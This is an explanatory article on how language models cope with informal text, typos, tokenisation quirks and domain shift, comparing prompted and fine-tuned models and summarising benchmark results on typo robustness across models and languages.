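# How Prompted Language Models Handle Informal Text and Changes of Domain, Compared with Fine-Tuned Models

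## What are informal text, in-context learning and domain shift?

A language model is a program trained on a very large collection of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. People use such models to label text, for example to decide whether a product review is favourable or to find the names in a news story. Two common ways to prepare a model for a labelling task are fine-tuning and prompting. Fine-tuning trains the model further on labelled examples of the task. Prompting leaves the model unchanged and puts instructions, often with a few examples, into the text it receives. Much of the text that companies and researchers want to label is user-generated, meaning unedited posts, comments and messages. Its spelling is irregular, and its conventions vary from one online community to the next. Both of these can make a model less accurate, and the loss may differ between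 fine-tuned and prompted models.

### The irregularities of informal text

Take an invented post about a concert:

> saw maya at teh o2 last nite n she was sooooo good 😭 new songs r sick, qué voz

"Teh" is a typo. "Nite" and "sooooo" are respellings that the writer presumably chose, and "n" and "r" are abbreviations. The first word and the names of the singer and the arena lack capitals, and there is no full stop. "Sick" is slang for excellent, the crying face expresses delight, and the post ends in Spanish ("what a voice"). *Treebanking User-Generated Content* (2020), a set of recommendations for marking up the grammar of online text, gives a more detailed list of eleven kinds of irregularity, including words wrongly split in two, changes made by autocorrect, and words transliterated from another script.

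Some of these features matter more for one task than for another. A missing capital hardly affects the mood of a post, but it removes a strong clue about which words are names. In *Annotating the Tweebank Corpus on Named Entity Recognition and Building NLP Models* (Jiang, Hua and colleagues, 2022), annotators labelled the names in 3,550 tweets, following guidelines that counted "joe biden" and "stanford" as names just like their capitalised forms. The tweets averaged about sixteen tokens, so they provided little context to make up for missing capitals.

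The concert post has a higher share of non-standard spellings than most real posts. Rewriting non-standard words in their standard form ("tmrw" as "tomorrow") is called lexical normalisation, and datasets built for it give a rough idea of how many words need changing. Rahbar (2026), in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, lists twelve such datasets, in which the share of tokens that needed changing ranged from 6.6% in Croatian to 37% in Turkish. In English it was 7.6%, or about one token in thirteen, compared with five of the eighteen words in the invented post, not counting errors in capitalisation.

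### Accidents and choices

Engineers often call all of this noise. In their survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) report that researchers in the field use "noise" and "misspelling" more or less interchangeably for any non-standard spelling. Sociolinguists dislike both words because they imply that the writer made a mistake. They prefer "spelling variation", which can show that a writer belongs to a group or speaks a regional dialect. Writers can also change spellings to get past a censor, and spammers do so to get past filters while keeping the text understandable to human readers.

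Readers judge accidental misspellings differently from deliberate ones. Nguyen and Rosseel (2025), in *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, showed 217 people pairs of short tweets that differed in the spelling of a single word. The seven types of respelling included deliberate ones, such as dropped g's ("workin"), stretched letters ("funnnn") and digits ("l8"), and typos, such as swapped letters ("certianly") and neighbouring keys ("shpuld"). On a scale from 0 to 100, the standard versions averaged 66 for formality and the non-standard versions 22, and readers guessed that the writers of the non-standard versions were about eleven years younger. The drop in formality varied by type. "See you tomorrow" fell from 71 to 11 when it became "See you 2morrow", while "It will certainly help" fell only from 76 to 35 with two letters swapped. Typos did more damage to the impression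 of carefulness. With two letters swapped, "I'm available today" lost 22 points for formality and 52 for carefulness.

Nguyen and Rosseel tested twelve language models on the same tweets. With both spellings in the prompt, the models' judgements of which respellings changed the impression most agreed moderately with people's (correlations between 0.21 and 0.58). When each prompt held only one version, no model's correlation exceeded 0.18. Most models still ranked the tweets broadly as people did, so they had picked up some of the informality, but they were poor at judging how much a particular spelling contributed to it. In ordinary use, a post comes without a standard-spelling version for comparison.

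Cleaning up informal text beforehand can therefore remove useful information. Normalising "sooooo" to "so" removes emphasis, which is evidence about sentiment, and Sperduti and Moreo point out that normalisation can also remove dialect features that some tasks need. A program cannot simply correct the accidental errors and keep the deliberate choices, because, as Nguyen and Rosseel warn, nobody can establish a writer's intention from the text alone. For example, "teh" could be a typo or a running joke, depending on the writer.

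### Fine-tuning and in-context learning

Suppose someone wants to sort posts into positive and negative and has 10,000 correctly labeled posts. Here are four ways to classify the concert post. The instruction in the first three could be the one from *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), a study of examples in prompts: "You are doing sentiment analysis. Only output positive or negative."

| Method | What the model receives along with the concert post | What happens beforehand |
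|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | The instruction | Nothing |
| Few-shot, fixed demonstrations | The instruction and the same two labelled posts every time: "best pizza ive ever had" (positive), "train cancelled again" (negative) | Someone picks the two posts |
| Few-shot, retrieved demonstrations | The instruction and two labelled posts found for this input: "her new album is sick" (positive), "front row n still couldnt hear her" (negative) | Someone makes the 10,000 labelled posts searchable |
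| Fine-tuning | Nothing else | Training adjusts the model on the 10,000 labelled posts |

The prompted versions end with "The answer is", and the model supplies the next word. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes this step as scoring a set of possible answers, *Y*. Given the post *x* and the rest of the prompt *C* (the instruction and any examples), the model gives each answer *y* in *Y* a score *f*(*y*, *C*, *x*), usually the probability that *y* comes next. The prediction is the answer with the highest score. Changing the examples changes *C* and therefore the scores, but it doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine its output.

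In-context learning means doing a task from labelled examples in the prompt, called demonstrations, without changing the model's weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3, established the terms zero-shot for a prompt with only an instruction, one-shot for a prompt with a single demonstration, and few-shot for a prompt with more. Few-shot prompts in that paper typically had a few dozen demonstrations, while later experiments often use about four. In other parts of machine learning, "few-shot learning" usually does involve changing the weights, but with very little data.

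Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. For each labelled post in turn, training adjusts the weights slightly to make the right label more probable. The posts are not in the input afterwards, so what the model learned from them is stored only in the weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* lists strong performance on many benchmarks as the main advantage of fine-tuning. For few-shot prompting, it lists a much smaller need for labelled data and a lower risk of learning the peculiarities of a large but narrow training set. The second advantage amounts to a prediction that prompted models will cope better when the text changes.

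Prompting also has a practical advantage, since some companies let customers send text to a model but not retrain it. However, its results depend on details of the prompt that should not matter. The survey *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which, on some tasks, changing only the order of the demonstrations took a model from near-random guessing to the best results then known.

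Retrieval is meant to choose better demonstrations. The usual method turns every labelled post into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same to the new input and copies the labelled posts with the closest embeddings into the prompt. One of the first tests of this method, *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (2021), covered several tasks. For sentiment, it retrieved three demonstrations at a time from a set of single sentences from film reviews, while the inputs were whole reviews from IMDB. Even this early test therefore took its demonstrations and inputs from different sources, though both were about films.

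### Domains and two ways they shift

A domain is a body of text with its own topics, style and relation between what people write and what they mean. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* that the boundaries are loose. In their sentiment data, reviews of books, beauty products and airlines are separate domains. The source domain supplies the labelled examples, the target domain supplies the input, and a domain shift is any difference between the two. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, distinguish two types of shift, which can occur together.

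In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input does not. Suppose the labelled examples are newspaper concert reviews ("she was so good") and the inputs are social media posts ("she was sooooo gd"). Both are positive, and the only difficulty is that the labelled examples contain little text that looks like the posts.

Posterior drift is a change in how probable each label is for the same input. For example, "This is sick" is praise when posted under a new song and disgust when posted under a report of animal cruelty. *Overcoming Language Variation in Sentiment Analysis with Social Attention* (Yang and Eisenstein, 2015) uses the same word as its example, contrasting Taylor Swift's "this sick beat" with a politician's description of a rival as "sick rather than just mean and evil". Those two phrases are not strictly a case of drift, because the other words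 in each make the meaning clear, and a good enough model could label both correctly in any domain. Drift occurs when the text is ambiguous and only knowledge of the community can settle the label, as is often true of short posts.

The variation is systematic enough to be useful. Yang and Eisenstein found that the errors of a simple word-list method clustered among Twitter users who were connected to each other, and a classifier that used these connections did 2–3% better than similar ones that did not. *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora* (2016) estimated the sentiment of common words separately in 250 communities on the discussion site Reddit. "Soft" came out positive in a forum about women's perspectives and negative in one about sport, while "crazy" and "insane" came out negative in the first and positive in the second.

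Drift can also come from the people who label the data. *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation* (2018) treats annotators' errors as a case of drift in which the texts are identical but the labels differ because people make mistakes. If one team of annotators reads 😭 as grief and another as delight, examples labelled by the first will mislead a model about posts labelled by the second. Other names for roughly the same thing include "concept drift" and "conditional shift", which Zhu and colleagues mention.

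What counts as domain shift depends on how the model was adapted to the task. Calderon and colleagues write that a fine-tuned model faces domain shift when its input comes from a different domain than its labelled training data. A few-shot model faces it when the input comes from a different domain than the demonstrations in the prompt. An airline that fine-tunes a model on book reviews and runs it on passengers' complaints has the first kind of shift. If it instead pastes four book reviews into the prompt above each complaint, it has the second. Retrieving demonstrations similar to each complaint helps only as far as the collection allows, because a search through nothing but book reviews can only return book reviews. A zero-shot model has no labelled examples that could differ in domain from the input, but its original training text may still resemble one domain more than another.

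By these definitions, a misspelling that doesn't change the meaning is a small covariate shift, but researchers have mostly studied misspellings and changes of domain separately. Calderon and colleagues class artificially altered spellings as "synthetic" shifts and study natural ones instead, chiefly changes of topic or genre. Some of their texts are user-generated, including Reddit posts, but they did not vary the spelling. Experiments on misspellings often swap or replace letters in a fixed set of texts without changing the topic. Good results on one kind of test therefore don't show that a model will do well on the other.

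### Scores and drops

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. It misleads when one answer is far more common than the rest. In the test portion of the tweets that Jiang and colleagues annotated, 1,183 of 19,112 tokens belong to names, so a program that never marks a name is useless for finding names but still right on 94% of tokens.

F1 guards against this by combining two questions. Precision is the share of the program's finds that are correct, and recall is the share of the things to be found that it did find. Say a set of posts contains 12 names, and a program marks 8 stretches of text of which 6 really are names. Its precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and its recall 6/12, or 0.50. F1 is their harmonic mean:

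F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.50 / (0.75 + 0.50) = 0.60

The F1 score is closer to the lower of precision and recall than an ordinary average is, and a program that finds nothing scores zero. Researchers often report it on a scale from 0 to 100. For a task with several labels, they compute F1 for each label and average the results. The Twitter sentiment contest whose data Yang and Eisenstein used averages the F1 scores for positive and negative posts and leaves out neutral ones.

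A score of this kind is absolute, meaning that it measures how well a model does on a given set of texts. A drop measures how much the score falls when the domain changes. Calderon and colleagues describe a case in which the model with the smaller drop was not the better one. The task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

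| Model | F1, examples from the same domain | F1, examples from another domain | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with four demonstrations | 87.0 | 86.0 | 1.0 |
| Best fine-tuned model | 91.0 | 89.0 | 2.0 |

The fine-tuned model lost twice as much and was still three points ahead after the shift. A program that answers "positive" to every post has no drop, because its accuracy is 50% on any collection with equal numbers of both labels. Someone choosing a model for a new community therefore needs its absolute score there. The drop shows how much accuracy a model loses when its examples come from elsewhere, but the size of the drop depends on the baseline, which can be the model's score in the source domain (the source drop) or the score it would reach with examples from the target (the target drop).

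## What does a misspelled word do inside a language model?

A language model processes text as tokens rather than letters. Before the model runs, a program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each one with a number. A misspelling changes the tokens, so the model has to infer the intended word from fragments that rarely occur together.

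### From text to tokens

Most current models use a tokeniser built by byte-pair encoding, a procedure described in *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The procedure starts with a large collection of text cut into bytes, the units in which computers store text (one byte per letter in English). It finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often, joins them into a new piece, adds it to the vocabulary and repeats. For "cat", it might join "a" and "t", then "c" and "at", then "cat" and the space before it. To tokenise a new text, the program applies the same joins in the same order, so it always splits a given word the same way.

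A tokeniser joins the pieces of a frequent word into a single token but leaves a rare string in pieces. Which strings are rare depends on the text used to build the tokeniser. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, point out that a tokeniser built from web pages full of the typo "teh" is more likely to have a token for it than one built from carefully edited text. Most typos are not that common. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*. The word "young" is one token, but the tokeniser splits the typo "youneg" into "you", a common word with an unrelated meaning, and "neg".

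Changing the case has a similar effect. "Y" and "y" are different bytes, so "YOUNG" cannot match the vocabulary entry for "young", and words in capitals tend to be split into more pieces because they are rarer. Removing a space can also change the split. When the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count") is written without its space, the Llama 3.2 tokeniser splits it into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", where "ns" contains letters from both words.

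Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, found that changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens across five families of tokenisers, while deleting a whole word altered only 1.0 to 1.7. (The misspelling "Youneg" counts as two altered tokens because one is replaced and one is added.) But among edits that altered the same number of tokens, word edits shifted the model's representation of the text about three times as far as character edits. The fragments of a misspelled word apparently still carry much of its meaning.

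### Clues to the intended word

Web text contains plenty of misspellings, so a model may have learned the common ones the same way it learned ordinary words. Experiments show that adding misspellings to the training text can help. Tao and colleagues trained several language models further on noisy text and then changed 10% of the characters in their input. The extra training cut the resulting shift in the models' next-token predictions from 0.30 to 0.17, on a scale where 0 means no change and 0.69 means no overlap. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) describes versions of BERT, an older language model, that were trained on text with the inner letters of each word scrambled. They performed nearly as well as a version trained on clean text.

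The same BERT study found that the model could also use the surrounding words to tell apart words that can become identical when their inner letters are scrambled, such as "form" and "from". However, *Word Form Matters* (2025) reports that context made little difference to how well models reconstructed scrambled words, and that they relied mainly on the form of the word itself. The two results are compatible because context matters most when the spelling fits more than one word, and such cases were rare in a large collection of British English.

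### Reassembling the word

The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (32 in the 2023 model Llama 2 7B). In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. Attention in these models can't use later tokens, so when a word is split into several tokens, the last token's vector is the first that can combine information from all of them.

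Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether it does. They took words that Llama 2 7B normally receives as one token, split them artificially ("cats" into "ca" and "ts"), and fed them to the model after the 100 tokens that preceded them in the original text. At every layer, they found the vocabulary entry closest to the last fragment's vector. By about layer 15, this entry was the original word in more than 80% of cases. When they created typos by swapping, deleting or inserting letters, the figure peaked at about 40%, though two thirds of the misspelled words matched the original in at least one layer. Leaving out the preceding text lowered the scores only slightly, which again suggests that most of the evidence is in the word itself.

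To find out which steps in a model combine fragments into words, Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, copied internal vectors from one run of a model to another. Llama 2 7B reassembles "poor" well from "po" and "or", but does badly with "error" from "err" and "or". Copying one early attention output from the "poor" run into the "error" run made the model produce a vector close to the one for "poor". Over thousands of such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap between failure and success. In pairs that shared their first fragment, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore passes on which fragment came before, and the feed-forward network combines that information with the current fragment. All twelve models tested showed the same pattern, within the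 first 6–30% of their layers.

This process fails for some splits. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted sensible continuations such as "technology". When they split it into "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". All the words in these experiments were correctly spelled and had a token of their own, so the model may not process typos in quite the same way.

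Models also appear to depend on the reassembled words. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models questions split into single characters and removed the component corresponding to each original word from the models' internal vectors. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed it from the early layers onward, but hardly at all when they started in later layers, presumably because the models had already used the words by then. But reassembly doesn't explain why some models handle split text better than others. Qwen 2.5 7B lost only 2 to 9 points of accuracy on single characters, although only about half of the words were recoverable from its vectors. Llama 3.2 3B lost 31 to 36 points, even though 56–71% of the words were recoverable.

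Newer models also seem to repair typos early, but the exact layer depends on the method used to find it. In *iLens*, Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026) searched for the intended word behind a typo. When they compared the model's vectors directly with the vocabulary, the intended word entered the ten closest matches about 10% of the way through Qwen 3.5 9B and 12% of the way through OLMo 3 7B, on average, but almost never did so in Gemma 3 12B. When they used their own method, which lets the model finish processing one vector in isolation from the rest of the text, the intended word appeared 21–30% of the way through each of five models, including Gemma 3.

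### Neurons and attention heads that respond to typos

Tsuji and colleagues looked for parts of a model that specialise in typos. They asked the model to name the word that fits a definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan", and kept only definitions it got right when the spelling was correct. They then inserted random characters into the definitions ("a youneg s5wan"). Since a typo also changes the number of tokens, they added a control with the correct spelling but the same number of tokens as the typo version ("y" and "oung"). They defined "typo neurons" as the 0.5% of neurons (single units of a feed-forward network) whose activity rose most on typos compared with both the clean and control versions.

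With one typo per definition, Gemma 2 2B got 86% right. Switching off the typo neurons reduced this to 73%, while switching off as many random neurons had no real effect (87%). Switching off the typo neurons also reduced accuracy on clean definitions, from 100% to 84%, so the model uses these neurons for ordinary text too. All the models had many typo neurons in the middle layers, which Tsuji and colleagues associate with wider context. Gemma 2 also had many in the early layers, and Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had many in the late ones.

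The results for attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step, were weaker. In the 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2, switching off random heads did more damage than switching off the heads that responded most to typos. Tsuji and colleagues also warn that their method cannot distinguish parts that repair a typo from parts the typo disrupts. Their results give little reason to think models contain a separate spellchecker.

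### The same letters, split differently

A typo changes both the letters and the split. Zheng and colleagues isolated the effect of the split by leaving the text exactly as it was. If an underscore stands for the space, " cat" is normally the single token [_cat], but the vocabulary also allows [_, cat] and [_, c, at]. The study calls such alternatives non-canonical tokenisations. It used three models trained to follow instructions and gave them 20 benchmarks, either with a random split or with one token per character. The models had not met such splits in training, yet they kept most of their normal scores:

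| Model | Share of normal score kept, random split | Share kept, one token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Splitting text into smaller pieces generally did more harm, but an unusual split helped on a few tasks. For example, Llama 3.1 normally receives long numbers in groups of three digits counted from the left. Grouping the digits from the right raised its accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction from 36.5% to 70.2%.

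To see where the robustness comes from, Zheng and colleagues compared successive training stages of OLMo 2 and of Tülu 3, which is built on the Llama 3.1 base model. A base model has only learned to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on instructions paired with good answers, and later stages refine it further. Unlike fine-tuning on labelled data for one task, this produces a general model that people then prompt.

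The study split open-ended requests into single characters and scored the models' answers in three ways. Spelling was the share of words that appear in a list of the 10,000 most common English words. Grammaticality was one minus the number of grammar mistakes per word, as counted by an automatic checker. The win rate was how often another language model, acting as judge, preferred the answer to the one the tested model gave when the request was split normally.

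The base models failed, scoring at most 0.317 for spelling and 0.260 for grammaticality. When someone who likes to entertain asked for a recipe, one base model wrote about "haviin gauests at your hoome", which is badly spelled but on topic. The later versions did far better on all three measures, and much of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning alone.

Zheng and colleagues then repeated this stage on the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, varying the template and the training text. A plain question-and-answer template worked about as well as the usual chat format. With no template to separate instruction from answer, the spelling score fell from 0.786 to 0.070. It was also low, at 0.181, when they kept the template but filled it with passages cut in two instead of instructions and answers. The score seems to depend on the model learning that the answer is a separate piece of writing from the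 prompt.

Two more tests suggest why. Asked to repeat an oddly split word, the Llama 3.1 base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%. Asked to pick the misspelled word from a pair containing a real misspelling and a correctly spelled but oddly split word, they scored 48.2% and 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both versions recover the word but treat the odd split as a spelling mistake. The base model continues in the same faulty style, while the instruction-tuned one has learned to write fluently whatever the prompt looks like. If so, base models should do better at labelling than these scores suggest, because a one-word label gives them little chance to imitate bad spelling.

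The study's main limit is that it changes how words are split but not their letters. The pieces of an oddly split "cat" still add up to "cat", whereas "you" and "neg" contain a letter that doesn't belong. For Llama 2 7B, Kaplan and colleagues report that over 80% of split words were recovered but only about 40% of misspelled ones, which suggests that wrong letters make the task much harder. But the test breaks up every word, and real posts contain far fewer misspelled words than that. The scores in the table are therefore a poor guide to how much typos reduce accuracy.

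### Models that work on bytes

A model can also read bytes instead of tokens from a learned vocabulary. There are only 256 possible bytes, and a typo usually changes one or two of them. For example, "youneg" is "young" with one extra byte. Some models read characters instead, which has the same advantage. The byte-level approach suits lexical normalisation, and the ÚFAL system uses it for that task.

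Models that read characters or bytes cope better with noise in most comparisons. Tao and colleagues trained CANINE, a character-level model, and three subword models (models with ordinary tokenisers) in the same way to judge how similar sentences are. With 10% of the characters changed, CANINE kept 70% of its score on clean text and the others kept 49–55%. Byte-level models also beat a token-based one in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), although they were trained on clean text. In *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025), a subword model lost three times as much accuracy as a model that combines bytes and words when the prompt was put in capitals. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) reports a test of choosing the right ending, out of four, for a passage in capitals. A byte-level model scored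 39.7% and a token-based Llama 3.2 model 29.6%, while guessing would give 25%.

The advantage of byte-level models was smaller in the most controlled comparison. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their tokenisers, and native speakers altered the test questions by hand. The byte-level model lost 4% of its accuracy to English spelling and grammar errors, compared with an average of 11%. On a category of English noise that included typos and scanning errors, it lost 14%, against an average of 15%. The most robust model overall used TokenMonster, an unusual subword tokeniser that limits the number of ways the same word can be split. More consistent splitting may therefore bring some of the benefit without a byte-level model.

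The main drawback of byte-level models is that they have about four times as many positions to process, since a typical token covers about four bytes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained byte and subword models from scratch. The byte models predicted text better than subword models with the same number of parameters, but worse than subword models trained with the same amount of computation. Part of their advantage at equal size came from computing more, since subword models that ran through their layers four times closed most of the gap. Using bytes prevents the damage from a bad split, but the model still has to form words for itself. When one byte model copied text without spaces, attention in its middle layers concentrated near the ends of word-like chunks.

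Developers can now avoid most of the training a byte-level model needs by converting an existing subword model. *Bolmo* (2025) did this at 1 and 7 billion parameters, and the converted models matched or beat leading subword models of the same size and ran nearly as fast. Converting the 7-billion-parameter model took about 49 billion tokens of training, according to *One Byte, One Token* (2026), whereas training a subword model from scratch can take tens of trillions. Bolmo still groups bytes into longer units to save computation, but *One Byte, One Token* converts a 27-billion-parameter model to single bytes without grouping.

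## How much accuracy do spelling, capitalisation and punctuation errors cost?

Researchers usually measure how much spelling errors reduce accuracy by adding errors to test questions in a controlled way and comparing a model's scores on the clean and altered versions. These tests measure the effect of noise without a change of domain. With about one typo for every ten words, prompted models have typically lost between one and seven points of accuracy, but the loss depends heavily on the task, the model and the language.

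### Forty-one models on voice commands

Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 downloadable models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each model had to decide what a user of a voice assistant wants by choosing one of 60 labels, such as "play music" or "alarm query". The prompt listed the labels but gave no labelled examples. They took 500 commands from the MASSIVE dataset and made four damaged versions: one in lower case, one without punctuation, one with neighbouring words swapped, and one with random typos. They focus on the 28 models that got more than 30% of the clean commands right.

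Lower-casing the commands did not change the accuracy of any of the 28 models, probably because the commands were already in lower case. Removing capitals changes the tokens a model receives, and even trivial changes to an input usually change a few answers out of 500. If the inputs were identical, the scores would be too, because these models always chose the most probable next token. The result is therefore not evidence that models can do without capitals, which matter a good deal for recognising names.

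Removing punctuation raised accuracy by 0.24 points on average, with effects on individual models ranging from a gain of 1.9 points to a loss of 0.8. The commands averaged only seven words, so they probably contained little punctuation, and the effect could differ for longer texts. Swapping neighbouring words lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on average.

Typos lowered accuracy far more, with reported losses ranging from 1.3 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 25.9 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The paper calls these percentage points, but they can't be, because accuracy on 500 commands can only change in steps of 0.2 points and neither figure is a multiple of 0.2. The figures do fit relative losses. For example, Qwen2-7B-Instruct got 359 clean commands right, and its reported loss of 11.7 matches a drop of 42 commands, which is 11.7% of 359 but only 8.4 percentage points on the full 500. If all the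 figures are relative, the losses range from about 0.8 to 13.4 percentage points.

Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate model on clean commands, at 71.8%, but its reported loss from typos was nine times that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 62.4% on clean commands. Ganesh and colleagues recommend Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for text with many typos. However, if the reported losses are percentages of each model's accuracy on clean commands, Qwen2-7B-Instruct still scored higher on the misspelled ones, by about 63.4% to 61.6%.

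Neither figure is precise. Ganesh and colleagues generated the typos from a single random seed and do not state how many characters they changed. With 500 commands, the margin of error on each accuracy score is about four points either way. The largest loss, by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, may also be due to the experiment's 20-token output limit rather than misreading. This is a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. A smaller version scored zero on the clean commands because its reasoning used all 20 tokens.

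### Error rates and tasks

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, controlled the error rate with MulTypo, a program that imitates human typing errors. It picks words at random, favouring long ones, and either replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds a letter, drops a letter, or swaps two adjacent letters typed with different hands. It doesn't change numbers, whether written in digits or in words. English-speaking raters judged the typos natural in an average of 10 of 15 sentences from MulTypo, compared with about 5 of 15 from a program that made the same four kinds of error without regard to the keyboard layout.

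The study tested 18 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, usually with three demonstrations in the prompt. It added typos at rates of 10, 40 and 70 per hundred words but left the instructions clean. In the English normalisation data described earlier, 7.6% of tokens needed changing, so the lowest rate is the closest to ordinary informal text and the other two are stress tests.

Typos lowered scores least on natural language inference, where the average score of the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models hardly changed at a 10% typo rate. On multiple-choice questions about a passage, it fell from just over 50 to about 45. On grade-school maths problems, it fell from about 40 on clean text to about 27 at the 70% rate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that typos disrupt multi-step reasoning more than classification. Guessing may also explain part of the gap, because inference has three possible answers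 and a random guess is right about a third of the time, whereas a guess is rarely right on a maths problem with an open answer.

Larger and newer models lose less accuracy on maths. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies MulTypo to GSM8K, a set of English grade-school maths problems. It tests models including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the most recent in any of these experiments, though both developers have since released newer ones.

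| Model | Accuracy, no typos | 10% typo rate | 40% typo rate | 70% typo rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8% | 95.5% | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5% | 94.1% | 92.2% | 88.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 87.2% | 85.1% | 79.0% | 68.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 76.9% | 74.2% | 69.2% | 58.1% |

At the 10% rate, all four models lost between 1.3 and 2.7 points. The gap between large and small models became wide only at higher rates. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *GSM-Noise* that noise in maths problems hurt open models such as Llama and Qwen more than closed ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 is also open but held up almost as well as GPT-5.2, so size and training probably matter more than whether the weights are public.

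On IFEval, a benchmark of requests with conditions that a program can check, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 78.4% to 52.9% at the 70% typo rate, the largest drop of the four models. Some of this drop may come from how the benchmark works, because if a request to use the word "harvest" arrives as "harvets", a model that copies the misspelling fails the check. On AlpacaFarm, where another language model judges whether an answer is better than a reference answer, GPT-5.2's score fell only from 92.2% to 91.4%.

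Heavy typos can also make a question impossible to understand. Members of Liu and colleagues' team compared 45 original prompts, drawn from all six of their benchmarks, with the misspelled versions. Both the meaning and the key information survived in 88% of the prompts at the 10% rate, 77% at 40% and 63% at 70%. A drop in accuracy on the other prompts is partly due to the test, since no reader could be sure what the question was.

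### Model size, instruction tuning and demonstrations

Zhao and colleagues found that larger models usually lost a smaller share of their score, but not in every family. At a 10% typo rate, Gemma 3 lost 9.9% of its score at 1 billion parameters, 5.7% at 4 billion and 3.7% at 12 billion, averaged over tasks and languages. The three sizes of Qwen3, from smallest to largest, lost 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7%. Larger models always scored higher, with or without typos.

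Instruction tuning raised scores but did not reduce the losses. On maths, the instruction-tuned Gemma models fell from about 48 to 33 at the 40% rate, and instruction-tuned models often lost at least as many points as their base versions. Instruction tuning did help models handle oddly split words, but mainly by making their writing more fluent, and these tests score whether the answer is right.

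More demonstrations did not reduce the losses either. Zhao and colleagues compared prompts with zero, one, three and five demonstrations. Gemma's and Qwen's scores rose with up to three demonstrations, but the gap between their scores on clean and misspelled inputs stayed nearly the same. Demonstrations are still useful for labelling informal posts, because they raise accuracy on misspelled text about as much as on clean text.

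### Typing errors in other languages

The loss also depends on the language. These are the relative losses that Zhao and colleagues measured at a 10% typo rate, averaged over tasks:

| Model family | English | German | Russian | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 2.0% gain | 1.5% | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 4.7% | 17.5% |
| OLMo 2 | 3.0% | 6.4% | 15.8% | 5.9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are most robust in English and in other languages that have plenty of training text and use the Latin alphabet. The pattern generally holds, but there are exceptions. Qwen3's score fell more in English than in German or Russian. OLMo 2, trained mainly on English text, lost little in Bengali, but its score there was only about 20 to begin with.

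Common errors in French include leaving out apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai") and accents ("ecole" for "école"). *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested both, along with keyboard typos, on six models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models answered questions from seven tasks without demonstrations. In the more heavily damaged text, missing apostrophes affected about 5% of words, while missing accents and typos, tested separately, each affected about 10%. Averaged over the three kinds of error, the models' scores fell by 0.6 to 1.8 points. With keyboard typos alone, they fell by 0.9 to 4.0 points.

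These losses are probably smaller than they would be on real French text. Yu and colleagues protected numbers and important words from errors, and left out changes that would create a different word, such as "deux" ("two") from "d'eux" ("of them"). They also tested each kind of error separately, while a real message can contain all three.

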